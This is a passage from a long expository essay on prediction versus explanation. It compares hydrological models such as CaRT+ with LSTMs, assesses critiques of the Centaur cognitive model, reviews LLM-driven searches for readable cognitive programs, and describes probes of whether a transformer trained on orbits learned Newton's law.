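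In 2022 Feng and colleagues used a neural network to set HBV's parameters, training the two together. This differentiable HBV also came within 0.02 of the LSTM's score in the United States. HBV's equations seemed to be nearly good enough and to need only better parameters.

But the model was sixteen copies of HBV, each with its own parameters. All the copies received the same weather, and the forecast was the average of their flows. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) separated the effect of the copies from that of the network. With parameters that stayed constant over time, sixteen copies scored 0.71 and one copy scored 0.63. In the original study, letting the network change some parameters every day had added just 0.018.

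Averaging probably helps partly because land varies within a catchment. Xia gives the example of a store whose outflow grows with the fifth power of its contents, as in GR4J. If one such store is 20% fuller than average and another is 20% emptier, their mean outflow is (1.2⁵ + 0.8⁵)/2 = 1.41 times that of a store with average contents. A single store holding the average would therefore underestimate the outflow, but several copies with different parameters can come closer.

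The sixteen copies make the model harder to interpret. Each copy has 20 parameters, so each basin has 320, including sixteen different values for the capacity of the same soil.

### A good score with the wrong physics

A more serious objection to hybrids is that the network may make up for wrong equations. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this with a hybrid in which an LSTM chose new parameters for the conceptual model at every time step. It scored 0.84 in Britain. They then replaced the conceptual model with a single leaky bucket, and in another version with an arrangement of stores that made no hydrological sense. According to Poudel and Steinschneider's summary, all three hybrids performed comparably to a pure LSTM.

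The single bucket shows how this can happen. It releases *S*/*k* each day, like the draining store described earlier. If the bucket holds 50 mm, the network can set *k* to 5 when the river should carry 10 mm, or to 25 when it should carry 2 mm. The network is then predicting the flow itself, and the bucket only ensures that the water adds up over time. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against choosing between such hybrids by their flow scores alone.

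Physical structure may not make the network's task easier. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) measured how much the conceptual part contributes in British catchments. According to Xia's summary, the conceptual part does little to reduce the network's prediction work and can make that work harder.

The structure can still be useful for quantities other than flow. With a well-tested set of stores, the British hybrid reproduced soil moisture reasonably well without being trained on it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues consider access to such quantities the only advantage hybrids still have, since theirs never beat the LSTM.

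*Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* relies on this advantage in its global version of differentiable HBV. The model's simulations suggest that in some regions the share of rain that evaporates shifted by as much as 20% over two decades, as did the share of river flow that comes from groundwater. The evaporation finding has some independent support. Rain that doesn't evaporate mostly ends up in rivers, and on large rivers outside its training data, the model tracked changes in the ratio of river flow to rain better than established global models did. The groundwater finding depends more on HBV's equations, because river gauges measure only total flow.

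### Three laws and a refinement loop

Xia asked whether one set of equations, with fixed parameters for each catchment, could do what the sixteen copies did. The resulting model, CaRT+, follows three laws.

The first is conservation, meaning that storage changes only when water flows in or out. The second is dissipation. Water flows from high potential (roughly, a high water level) to low, so the flow between two volumes *i* and *j* is

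$$q_{ij}=L_{ij}\,(H_i-H_j),\qquad L_{ij}\ge 0$$

where *H* is potential and *L* measures how easily water passes. This law rules out part of GR4J. When GR4J's parameter X2 is positive, the second store gains more groundwater the fuller it gets. The water would eventually have to flow uphill, and nothing limits how much the store can gain.

The third law, aggregation, concerns what happens when a modeller averages varied land into a few stores. Suppose groundwater leaves through springs at different heights, and each spring's flow is proportional to the height of the water table above it. If the springs are spread evenly over heights from 0 to *x*ₘₐₓ, the average flow per spring at water-table height *h* is

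$$\bar q=\int_0^h a\,(h-x)\,\frac{dx}{x_{\max}}=\frac{a\,h^2}{2x_{\max}}.$$

When the water table doubles in height, every active spring flows faster and more springs become active, so the catchment's total flow quadruples even though no single spring follows a square law.

Averaging also hides how the water is distributed. A catchment can hold the same total after a wet week as after a dry one, yet release different amounts because different parts of it are wet. CaRT+ accounts for this with three variables that don't represent stored water but carry information about recent weather. They track how wet the hillslopes are, how wet the ground surface is, and how active the vegetation is.

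Xia began with a simpler model, CaRT, which has 11 parameters per catchment and is derived from GR4J. The laws allow four kinds of change: splitting a store, adding a flow, changing the formula for a flow, and letting weather or a memory variable adjust a flow. Xia looked for patterns in the errors, found a possible cause in the hydrological literature and added it in one of these ways. For example, CaRT predicted too much flow from US prairies. Prairies have many shallow hollows that must fill before water flows out, so Xia added a store for them. In rain-fed US basins, CaRT predicted too little flow in spring and too much in autumn, so Xia made evaporation follow the greening and fading of plants, which lag behind the temperature.

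Two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carried out much of this work. They could turn a diagnosed error into a trained and tested candidate within hours, which let Xia try more ideas. Xia guided the search and often redirected the agents. A change stayed if it improved predictions in a set of development years, either overall or for some types of catchment without making the overall result worse. The final test used 2011 to 2019. (Xia first adopted one feature, the British snow store, after seeing results for those years, and only then confirmed it on the development years.)

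CaRT+ uses no neural network in its daily calculations, but a small one sets each catchment's 35 parameters from attributes such as soil texture and elevation. This network runs once, before the simulation starts, so it can't compensate for bad equations day by day as the LSTM in the damaged hybrids could.

### How close did it come?

Xia compared CaRT+ with two LSTMs that received the same daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation data. One LSTM runs continuously through the whole record. The other, called entity-aware, uses the catchment's attributes to control how weather enters its memory. All scores below are median NSEs for single models, tested on the training rivers in later years.

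| Model | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| Differentiable HBV, sixteen copies | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| CaRT, 11 parameters | 0.845 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| CaRT+, 35 parameters | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM, continuous | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| LSTM, entity-aware | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 |

The Australian result is the most impressive because Xia had fixed the equations before adding any Australian data, although the parameters still had to be fitted there. Even the 11-parameter CaRT beat the sixteen copies of HBV, but the comparison used Xia's own version of differentiable HBV, which had a different training loss from the original.

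The LSTMs are again more accurate than the physical model when forecasters average the predictions of several LSTMs. Suppose the true flow is 11 mm and two networks predict 8 and 12. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5, but the mean prediction of 10 has a squared error of 1. The gain of 4 equals the squared distance of each prediction from their mean, so averaging helps more when the predictions are further apart.

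Xia trained each model three times from different random starting points. The three versions of CaRT+ made nearly the same predictions, so averaging them raised its US score by only 0.006, compared with 0.027 for the continuous LSTM. The averaged continuous LSTMs outscored the averaged CaRT+ by 0.011 in Britain, 0.012 in the United States and 0.010 in Australia. The averaged entity-aware LSTMs outscored it by 0.003 in Britain and 0.008 in the United States, and roughly tied with it in Australia.

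Averaging three networks takes little compute, so the LSTMs are still the better choice for a forecaster who cares only about accuracy. CaRT+ explains about one percentage point less of the variance in a typical river's flow. The gap may be larger where several weather datasets are available, because an LSTM can use them all and learn how to weight them, while CaRT+ needs a single rainfall figure for each day. The continuous LSTM also predicted low flows better in Britain and the United States.

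The Australian droughts don't support the common expectation that physical models do better in unusual years. In the driest test years, HBV predicted about two and a half times the measured flow in the median catchment. CaRT+ overpredicted by 17% and the continuous LSTM by 7%, and the LSTM also had the higher NSE.

### Are 35 parameters still readable?

Hydrologists can still test the parts of CaRT+ one at a time. Xia removed each of five groups of refinements in turn and retrained the model each time. In the United States, the evaporation group contributed most, 0.015 of the 0.031 gain over CaRT. In Britain, the group that controls the quick release of water from hillslopes contributed most, 0.006 of 0.015.

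Two groups made no difference to the median score in either country, but one of them matters a great deal for a few rivers. It lets the catchment exchange water with the land outside it. Costa Beck, a spring-fed stream in England, carries more water than falls on its catchment, and including the exchange group raises its NSE from −4.2 to 0.33. A hydrologist can check this explanation by looking for the underground source. An LSTM might also learn to predict the extra flow, but nothing in it would correspond to water arriving from outside.

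Other parts of the model are harder to follow. The fraction of hillslope connected to the river depends on hillslope wetness, soil wetness and groundwater. That fraction affects both how fast the quick store drains and how much runoff bypasses it. Two of the parameters that control these effects could probably offset each other, giving similar flows for different reasons.

The network that sets the parameters is itself a black box, with roughly 40,000 weights judging by its layer sizes. People can see from the equations what a soil capacity of 200 mm does, but they can't tell why the network produced that value. Poudel and Steinschneider found that replacing the catchment attributes in their differentiable HBV with physically meaningless values barely worsened predictions for the rivers it was trained on, in years outside the training period. The network may have used the attributes mainly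 to tell the rivers apart. If the same is true of CaRT+, its fitted soil capacities come mostly from the flow records and are weak evidence of how soil type affects rivers.

The three laws limit the form of the equations, but they don't prove that each process in the model is real. Xia took the processes from the literature and labels several of the formulas as postulated or heuristic. The damaged-structure experiment is a weaker objection to CaRT+ than to hybrids whose parameters change daily. Still, equations chosen because they predict flow could do so accurately and misrepresent the soil. Xia accepts that testing this requires measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation, and independent checks of the fitted parameters.

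### Rivers without gauges

Most rivers have no gauge, so a model often has to predict flow where nobody has measured it. Hydrologists call this prediction in ungauged basins and test it by keeping some gauged catchments out of training. CaRT+ loses much of its advantage in this test.

| Model | Britain, 64 catchments | United States, 68 | Australia, 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRT+ | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.614 |
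| LSTM, continuous | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.692 |
| LSTM, entity-aware | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.681 |

Xia compared the models catchment by catchment and found no clear difference in Britain. In the United States, only the entity-aware LSTM clearly outperformed CaRT+, while in Australia both of the other models did.

Some of CaRT+'s failures occur because it conserves water. Castle Creek in South Dakota loses water into porous rock, but the attributes don't show this. CaRT+ had no other outlet for that water, so the water became river flow in the model, and the prediction was 2.7 times the measured volume. The LSTM's prediction was 1.5 times the measured volume.

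A second cause affects all the held-out catchments. When the attributes fit several kinds of river, an LSTM can predict something like the average of their flows, which keeps its squared error down, but CaRT+ has to use a single set of parameters. Xia tested this explanation by adding random noise to the attributes, running the model 32 times and averaging the flows. With enough noise, the score rose to 0.704 in the United States and 0.708 in Australia, and the difference from the continuous LSTM was no longer clear. But Xia found those noise levels by trying several on the test catchments, and the same levels lowered the scores on gauged rivers. Averaging also makes the model harder to interpret, as with the sixteen HBVs, because there are 32 sets of parameters to read instead of one.

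Poudel and Steinschneider found that differentiable HBV worked about as well in new basins when given only latitude and longitude as when given 30 attributes of climate, land and soil. Much of its success in new basins may therefore come from reusing what it learned from nearby rivers, which would help little in a region with no gauges.

Transformers have not yet beaten LSTMs on ungauged rivers. Without flow data from a point downstream, the LSTM and the transformer that Akinrele and colleagues compared tied at a normalised NSE of 0.56. Normalised NSE is usually defined as 1/(2 − NSE), so this corresponds to an ordinary NSE of only about 0.21. Both networks were small and received only 256 hours of past weather, less than eleven days, so their inputs did not include snow that fell a month earlier. The LSTM did slightly better than the transformer when given the downstream flow, but that result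 applies only where there is a gauge nearby.

General-purpose forecasting models did worse than a specialised LSTM. *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's Chronos and a similar model called Sundial on 137 US catchments that the LSTM hadn't trained on. The typical error in streamflow, on a normalised scale, was 0.0161 for the LSTM, 0.0238 for Chronos and 0.0252 for Sundial. But the two general models received only one variable at a time, so they had to predict each river's flow from its past flow, without rainfall data.

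## Does a transformer that predicts human choices explain them?

Psychologists also have short formulas that describe how people learn and choose. In 2025, a model built from a transformer predicted people's choices better than nearly all of these formulas. But psychologists want to know why people choose as they do, and few need to forecast a volunteer's next choice. Higher accuracy is therefore a weaker reason for them to prefer a model than it is for a flood forecaster.

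### A learning rule worked by hand

In many experiments, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has to learn which one pays out more often. The Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes that people keep an estimate *V* of each machine's value. After a reward *r*, the estimate for the chosen machine moves part of the way toward it:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person learns nothing, and at 1 only the latest result counts. A second rule turns the two estimates into the probability of choosing machine 1:

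$$p_1=\frac{e^{\beta V_1}}{e^{\beta V_1}+e^{\beta V_2}}$$

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises they pick the machine with the higher estimate more reliably. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, simulated learners with α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and starting estimates of 0.5. Three trials for such a learner might go like this:

| Trial | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | Chance of choosing 1 | Choice | Reward | New estimate |
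|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 1 | 1 | *V*₁ = 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 65% | 1 | 0 | *V*₁ = 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 42% | 2 | 1 | *V*₂ = 0.750 |

The model gave the three actual choices probabilities of 50%, 65% and 58%. Psychologists usually report the negative log-likelihood averaged over choices, where lower is better. Here it is (0.69 + 0.43 + 0.55)/3, or 0.56, and random guessing would score 0.69.

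### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a single model for a wide range of experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had written out as text. The collection covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript describes the task, then lists each button the participant pressed and what happened next. The team left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained about 100 million additional weights, 0.15% of the number in Llama. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of the participants' responses.

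The main test used the 10% of participants whom the team had kept out of training. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for task-specific cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training (lower is better). These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the actual choice, while the cognitive models assigned 57%. Centaur performed better in all but one experiment.

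Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. In the version of the two-step task used to train Centaur, participants choose a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien to ask for treasure. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The researchers also tested Centaur on a slot-machine task with an added third option and on logic problems based on a law school admission test.

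| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks offer different numbers of options. Guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the cognitive model in the third row predicted choices about as well as guessing. Its parameters came from the two-option version of the task.

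The comparison in the first row also somewhat favors Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models with one set of parameters for all the training participants, whereas psychologists typically fit them to each person, as Namazova and colleagues point out. If one person has a learning rate of 0.1 and another 0.9, a shared value of 0.5 suits neither. Centaur can adapt to a new participant because it reads their earlier choices in the transcript. Its lead therefore reflects both a better account of how people choose in general and better adjustment to each individual, and we can't separate the two using the average scores.

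### Predicting a choice and producing one

Centaur predicts each choice from what the real participant did on every earlier trial, so even a very poor theory can do well. Suppose someone picks machine 1 fifty-five times, notices that the payouts have changed, and picks machine 2 for the next forty-five trials. A model that assigns 95% probability to the person's previous choice scores about 0.08, which is excellent. But when simulating choices on its own, the same model would switch at random about once in twenty trials, whatever the machines paid.

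Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices in the transcript in place of a person's. In their first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur had predicted choices in this task better than Llama, but it responded to the swap more weakly than Llama did. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. (The choices it had predicted came from simulated Rescorla–Wagner learners, not from people, though people do reverse their choices after a swap.)

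Their second task gives participants either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's own choices didn't show this effect. This conflicts with the findings of Binz and colleagues, who had used the same task to show that Centaur behaves like a person. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two teams used different measures, which may account for part of the disagreement. But a similar average reward is weak evidence of similar behavior, because quite different patterns of choice can earn the same number of points.

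In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this task. A task-specific model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur on its own made many more errors than people did. This counts against using Centaur to try out new experiments before recruiting volunteers, one of the uses that Binz and colleagues propose.

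### Does it use the task at all?

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's lead over cognitive models to patterns in the order of people's choices. They found that Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, and that it did worse in some other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had its largest leads over the cognitive models. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order always to answer J in another, and deleted everything except the letters the participant chose in a third. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two of the four in the third. Its scores fell in every condition, so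 it had been using some of the missing text. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The first two conditions are weak evidence for that conclusion. Even without the instructions, a transcript of their gardening task shows how leafy each tree was, whether the participant planted it and how many points they would have earned, so most readers could work out the task. The instruction to always press J tests obedience more than understanding, because anyone trying to predict a participant who plainly isn't always pressing J would ignore it too.

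The result with bare letters is harder to explain away, because the letters don't describe the task. They still carry indirect information about the rewards, since someone who has pressed J fifteen times in a row has probably found that J brings rewards. People also tend to repeat themselves out of habit, and a cognitive model without a habit term will miss this. The result therefore shows that a model can score well on these tasks without understanding them, and that some of the cognitive models Centaur beat were missing something simple.

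### What a theory has to rule out

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of the human mind. When they made simple changes to experiments or gave absurd instructions, Centaur's behaviour was wildly implausible. O'Grady (2025) described two of these tests in a news report for *Science*. According to figures quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people, and gave reaction times of 1 millisecond when prompted to.

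Centaur can recall 256 digits because a transformer can look back at any item in its context, so the 200th digit is no harder to retrieve than the second. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur learned from people who forget, but presumably only on lists of the length that such experiments use. A cognitive model with a limited memory store would fail at 256 digits even if it had never seen a list that long. This is the same out-of-distribution problem as before. Centaur's success with magic carpets doesn't show that it can avoid this problem, because changing a task's story doesn't change its demands on memory.

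Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind has to exclude some behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to repeat an action more often because it went unrewarded. The Rescorla–Wagner rule excludes the second, because when *r* is 0 and *V* is positive, *r* − *V* is negative and the estimate can only fall. If people did repeat actions more often because they went unrewarded, the rule would be wrong. They argue that Centaur could fit that behaviour as easily as real behaviour, along with almost any other data that contain regularities, which would make it a model of behaviour but not of cognition.

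This argument is convincing about the method, but less so about the finished model. The same transformer could probably be trained to predict invented people with backwards memories. But once trained on real people, Centaur makes predictions that can fail, and some did fail in the tests above. Binz and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that it has learned something specifically human. In a set of games where players guess the next move of either a person or an artificial player, Centaur guessed right 64% of the time for people and 35% for the artificial player. Human players had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

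Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. That figure counts all of Llama's weights, but Centaur's developers trained only about ten parameters per choice. The scores come from participants whose data the model had never seen, so simple memorising can't explain them. Orr and colleagues make a stronger objection about the task format, because people saw pictures and worked against the clock, while Centaur read a text version that nobody has given to human volunteers. A fair comparison would give both the same task.

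Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the ascription fallacy, which is applying a psychological theory of how people produce their answers to a machine because it gives the same answers. To show that matching answers are weak evidence that the machine works the way a person does, they gave five ordinary language models text about how rewards work in the two-step task, without training them on human choices. The models came close to Centaur's score, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

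The experiment is less solid than the argument. The team couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted the answers. But they had set the models to return the most probable answer every time, so any variation came from inconsistencies between runs and needn't match the models' probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues say that the scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. Binz and colleagues' own results support the argument better. Llama, with no training on Psych-101, scored 0.63 on the magic carpets and the psychologists' model scored 0.61, and hardly anyone would call Llama a theory of how people plan. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, draw a parallel with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false account of how they move.

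Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote the Centaur paper, have since conceded part of this in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. They accept that models like Centaur may rely on shortcuts, drift toward simulating an average person and fail in unfamiliar conditions, though they still say that Centaur's simulated data are often hard to distinguish from people's. They recommend using such models to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test on human volunteers, and continually checking the simulations against real behaviour.

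### A black box as a measuring instrument

A model that explains nothing can still show how much there is to explain. Like squared error, the average negative log-likelihood splits into noise, *H*, and the model's own shortfall, *D*:

$$\text{NLL}=H+D,\qquad D\ge 0$$

Nobody knows *H*, so a score of 0.56 could mean that a theory is poor or that people are erratic. But if a black box scores 0.44 on the same choices from the same information, *H* can't be above 0.44, and the theory must be missing at least 0.12. The black box may have a shortfall too, so 0.12 is a minimum. (These are long-run averages, and small samples add error.)

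Psychologists can then look at the choices that the black box predicts well but the readable model predicts badly. This method, scientific regret minimisation, used to need a large dataset for every experiment to train the black box. Centaur is already trained, so Binz and colleagues could try the method on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

The participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The team first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to describe what people were doing. One of its answers was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert who rated them differently. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies that earlier researchers had considered. Its AIC, a measure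 of misfit that adds 2 for each fitted parameter, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

The team then examined the ten choices with the largest gap between the two models. In all of the telling cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. In one, experts 1 and 4 approved of product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 approved of product B. The rule counts two against three and says B, but the participant took A. So the team replaced the two steps with a blend:

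$$\text{score}=\sigma\,(\text{expert-first score})+(1-\sigma)\,(\text{number of good ratings})$$

The expert-first score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. With σ = 0.9, the blended scores are 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so the model now favors A. The AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. A formula with two parameters per person thus did about as well as a model with 70 billion, although the formula had the advantage of being fitted to the same choices it was scored on.

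The formula doesn't support Binz and colleagues' conclusion that people combine two rules of thumb rather than simply adding up weighted ratings, because a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With σ = 0.9, the experts' weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and a person who trusted the experts in those proportions without using either rule of thumb would make exactly the same choices. The repair did show that people discount the weaker experts more steeply than the original weighted model assumed (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), and by different amounts. The mental process that produces the weights is still unknown, and Centaur can't help identify it because both accounts predict the same choices.

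### Networks small enough to read

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the network small enough for people to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained recurrent networks with one to four memory units on individual animals' and people's choices in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than the classic models and about as well as much larger networks.

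A graph can show how a network with a single unit works. It plots the unit's value after a trial against its value before, with a separate line for each combination of choice and reward. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would give straight lines with a slope of 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5, a reward raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 0.9 to 0.95. If the network's line bends, people learn faster from some starting points than from others, whereas the classic rule has a constant learning rate. A network with four units is already harder to graph, and the method may not work for tasks much more complex than simple choices between a few options.

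Disentangled recurrent networks, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2023, start larger and lose unneeded channels during training. Training adds noise to each channel that carries information from one trial to the next, and penalises the network for reducing that noise enough to use the channel. A channel stays in use only if it improves predictions by more than the penalty. This is the penalised training that Rudin and colleagues describe, with the penalty on memory. On artificial data from known cognitive models, the method recovered the form of those models. On rats' choices in a slot-machine task, it produced simple, readable models, but the process that generated those choices is unknown.

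### Programs written by language models

Some recent work searches directly for a readable program instead of training a network. A language model writes a short program that predicts the next choice, and software fits the program's parameters to the data and scores it. The language model then receives the best programs so far and writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats. Symbolic regression assembles formulas from small pieces, whereas this method also draws on the psychology in the language model's training data, including ideas that were fashionable in the field.

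Castro and colleagues (2025) applied their version, CogFunSearch, to data from people, rats and fruit flies in a reward-learning task, and its programs beat the best existing cognitive model for each species. GeCCo, by Rmus and colleagues (2025), matched or beat the best published models on four human datasets covering decisions, learning, planning and memory. Both were compared with classic models, which Centaur and the small networks had also beaten.

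Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, analyzed 129,087 choices by 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents with exploitable habits. They used AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, to look for programs that predicted well and were easy to read, as measured by a count of the operations and variables in the code. These programs predicted people's moves better than the baselines did, including a black-box recurrent neural network. A black box's score therefore isn't always the best accuracy possible. A network that has to learn everything from one dataset can fall well short of it, and a psychologist who stopped improving a model once it matched this network would have stopped too early.

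The simplest of the top programs for modeling how people play keeps a running value for each move and a model of what the opponent will do next. When the team ran the same search on games played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found a program with a more complex model of the opponent. This is consistent with the fact that language models at that level won more often than people did.

Search of this kind will exploit any loophole in the scoring. A program could "predict" a choice by reading it from the data. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, guard against this by scrambling later entries in the data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. Their system, DisCo, also removes parameters that duplicate each other. The table gives the results for held-out participants:

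| Task | People in the dataset | Best classic model | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (two-step task) | 548 | 255.2 | 221.2 |
| Learning (payouts that move) | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 |

The scores are BIC values, where lower is better. The DisCo column averages five runs from whichever starting program worked best. BIC equals −2 log *L* plus a penalty of log *n* for each parameter, where *L* is the likelihood and *n* is the number of choices. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters on the first half of each person's trials and computed BIC on the second half. Testing on held-out trials already penalizes overfitting, so using BIC penalizes complexity twice. In the learning task, the second half has 45 trials, so dropping one parameter lowers the score by 3.8 even if the predictions don't improve. DisCo's advantage in that task was 5.4.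 Its gain of 34 in the planning task is much harder to explain by a smaller number of parameters.

Programs can also describe individual mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A language model took a program that solves the puzzle and edited a few lines until it produced a given person's wrong answer exactly. This worked for 3,636 of 7,402 wrong answers, or 49%. The edited programs were shorter than the correct ones, by more than the editing procedure alone would cause, which suggests that people settle for rules that are too simple.

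This is fitting after the fact, since the language model saw the answer it had to reproduce. Only about 23% of the reproduced answers came from programs that fit even one of the examples the person had been shown. If the remaining programs matched people's actual rules, those people adopted rules that failed on every example they had seen. Some people may have done that, but in other cases the program probably produced the same grid using a different rule from the person's.

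For half of the reproduced answers, two or more programs fitted equally well. Jagadish and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty for automated search, and suggest using brain recordings to choose between programs that predict the same behaviour. This is possible because a readable model specifies quantities that nobody observes directly. In the three trials above, the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies a prediction error, *r* − *V*, of +0.5, then −0.75, then +0.5. Another program might make the same choices likely without computing this error, and a brain signal that rose and fell with it would count against that program.

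## Do accurate sequence models find the underlying law, and do they hold up when conditions change?

Psychologists can't check whether a network has found the true process behind people's choices, because nobody knows what that process is. Planetary orbits make a cleaner test. Kepler predicted where planets would be from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained that shape with a force between any two bodies,

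$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where the *m*s are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A transformer that predicts orbits could have learned Kepler's geometry, Newton's force or neither.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They trained a transformer of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² has the same formula as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for rivers, so the typical error was under 1% of the spread in positions.)

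To find out what the network had learned, they developed the inductive bias probe. A model with only a few examples of a new task has to extrapolate, and its extrapolations show which situations it treats as alike. The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a line of five positions. The team trained sequence models on lists of moves, each of them left, right or stay. Different lists can end in the same place. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2. The probe then works like this:

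1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 lists with the labels of their final positions.
3. Have the model label other lists.
4. Do all this 100 times, drawing the labels at random again each time.

If the model tracks the counter's position, lists that end in the same place should always get the same label, and lists that end in different places should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues scored each property from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. Every model always picked a legal next move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

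Work on the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict well without a full record of the situation. A model trained to predict the next move was trained further to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves, because predicting the next move had required only part of the board.

For orbits, the equivalent of the counter's position is the set of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit network did badly on this version of the probe, giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

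The team also tried a more direct test. They trained the network further on examples of the true force, then used symbolic regression to find a formula linking its predicted forces to the masses and the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which ignores distance and can only vary between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth–sun distance, the range in the simulations, weakens the force by a factor of 19,600. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

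The network probably does not store five laws matching the five formulas. Symbolic regression returns the best-fitting formula it finds even when the predictions follow no compact formula, and that formula can easily change from sample to sample.

The orbits alone could not reveal the force, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, which had no effect on its simulated orbit. Vafa and colleagues made the test possible by including two true forces from every test system in the training data, which is enough to determine the masses' contribution. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. Its formula was *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

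### What it took to get the force

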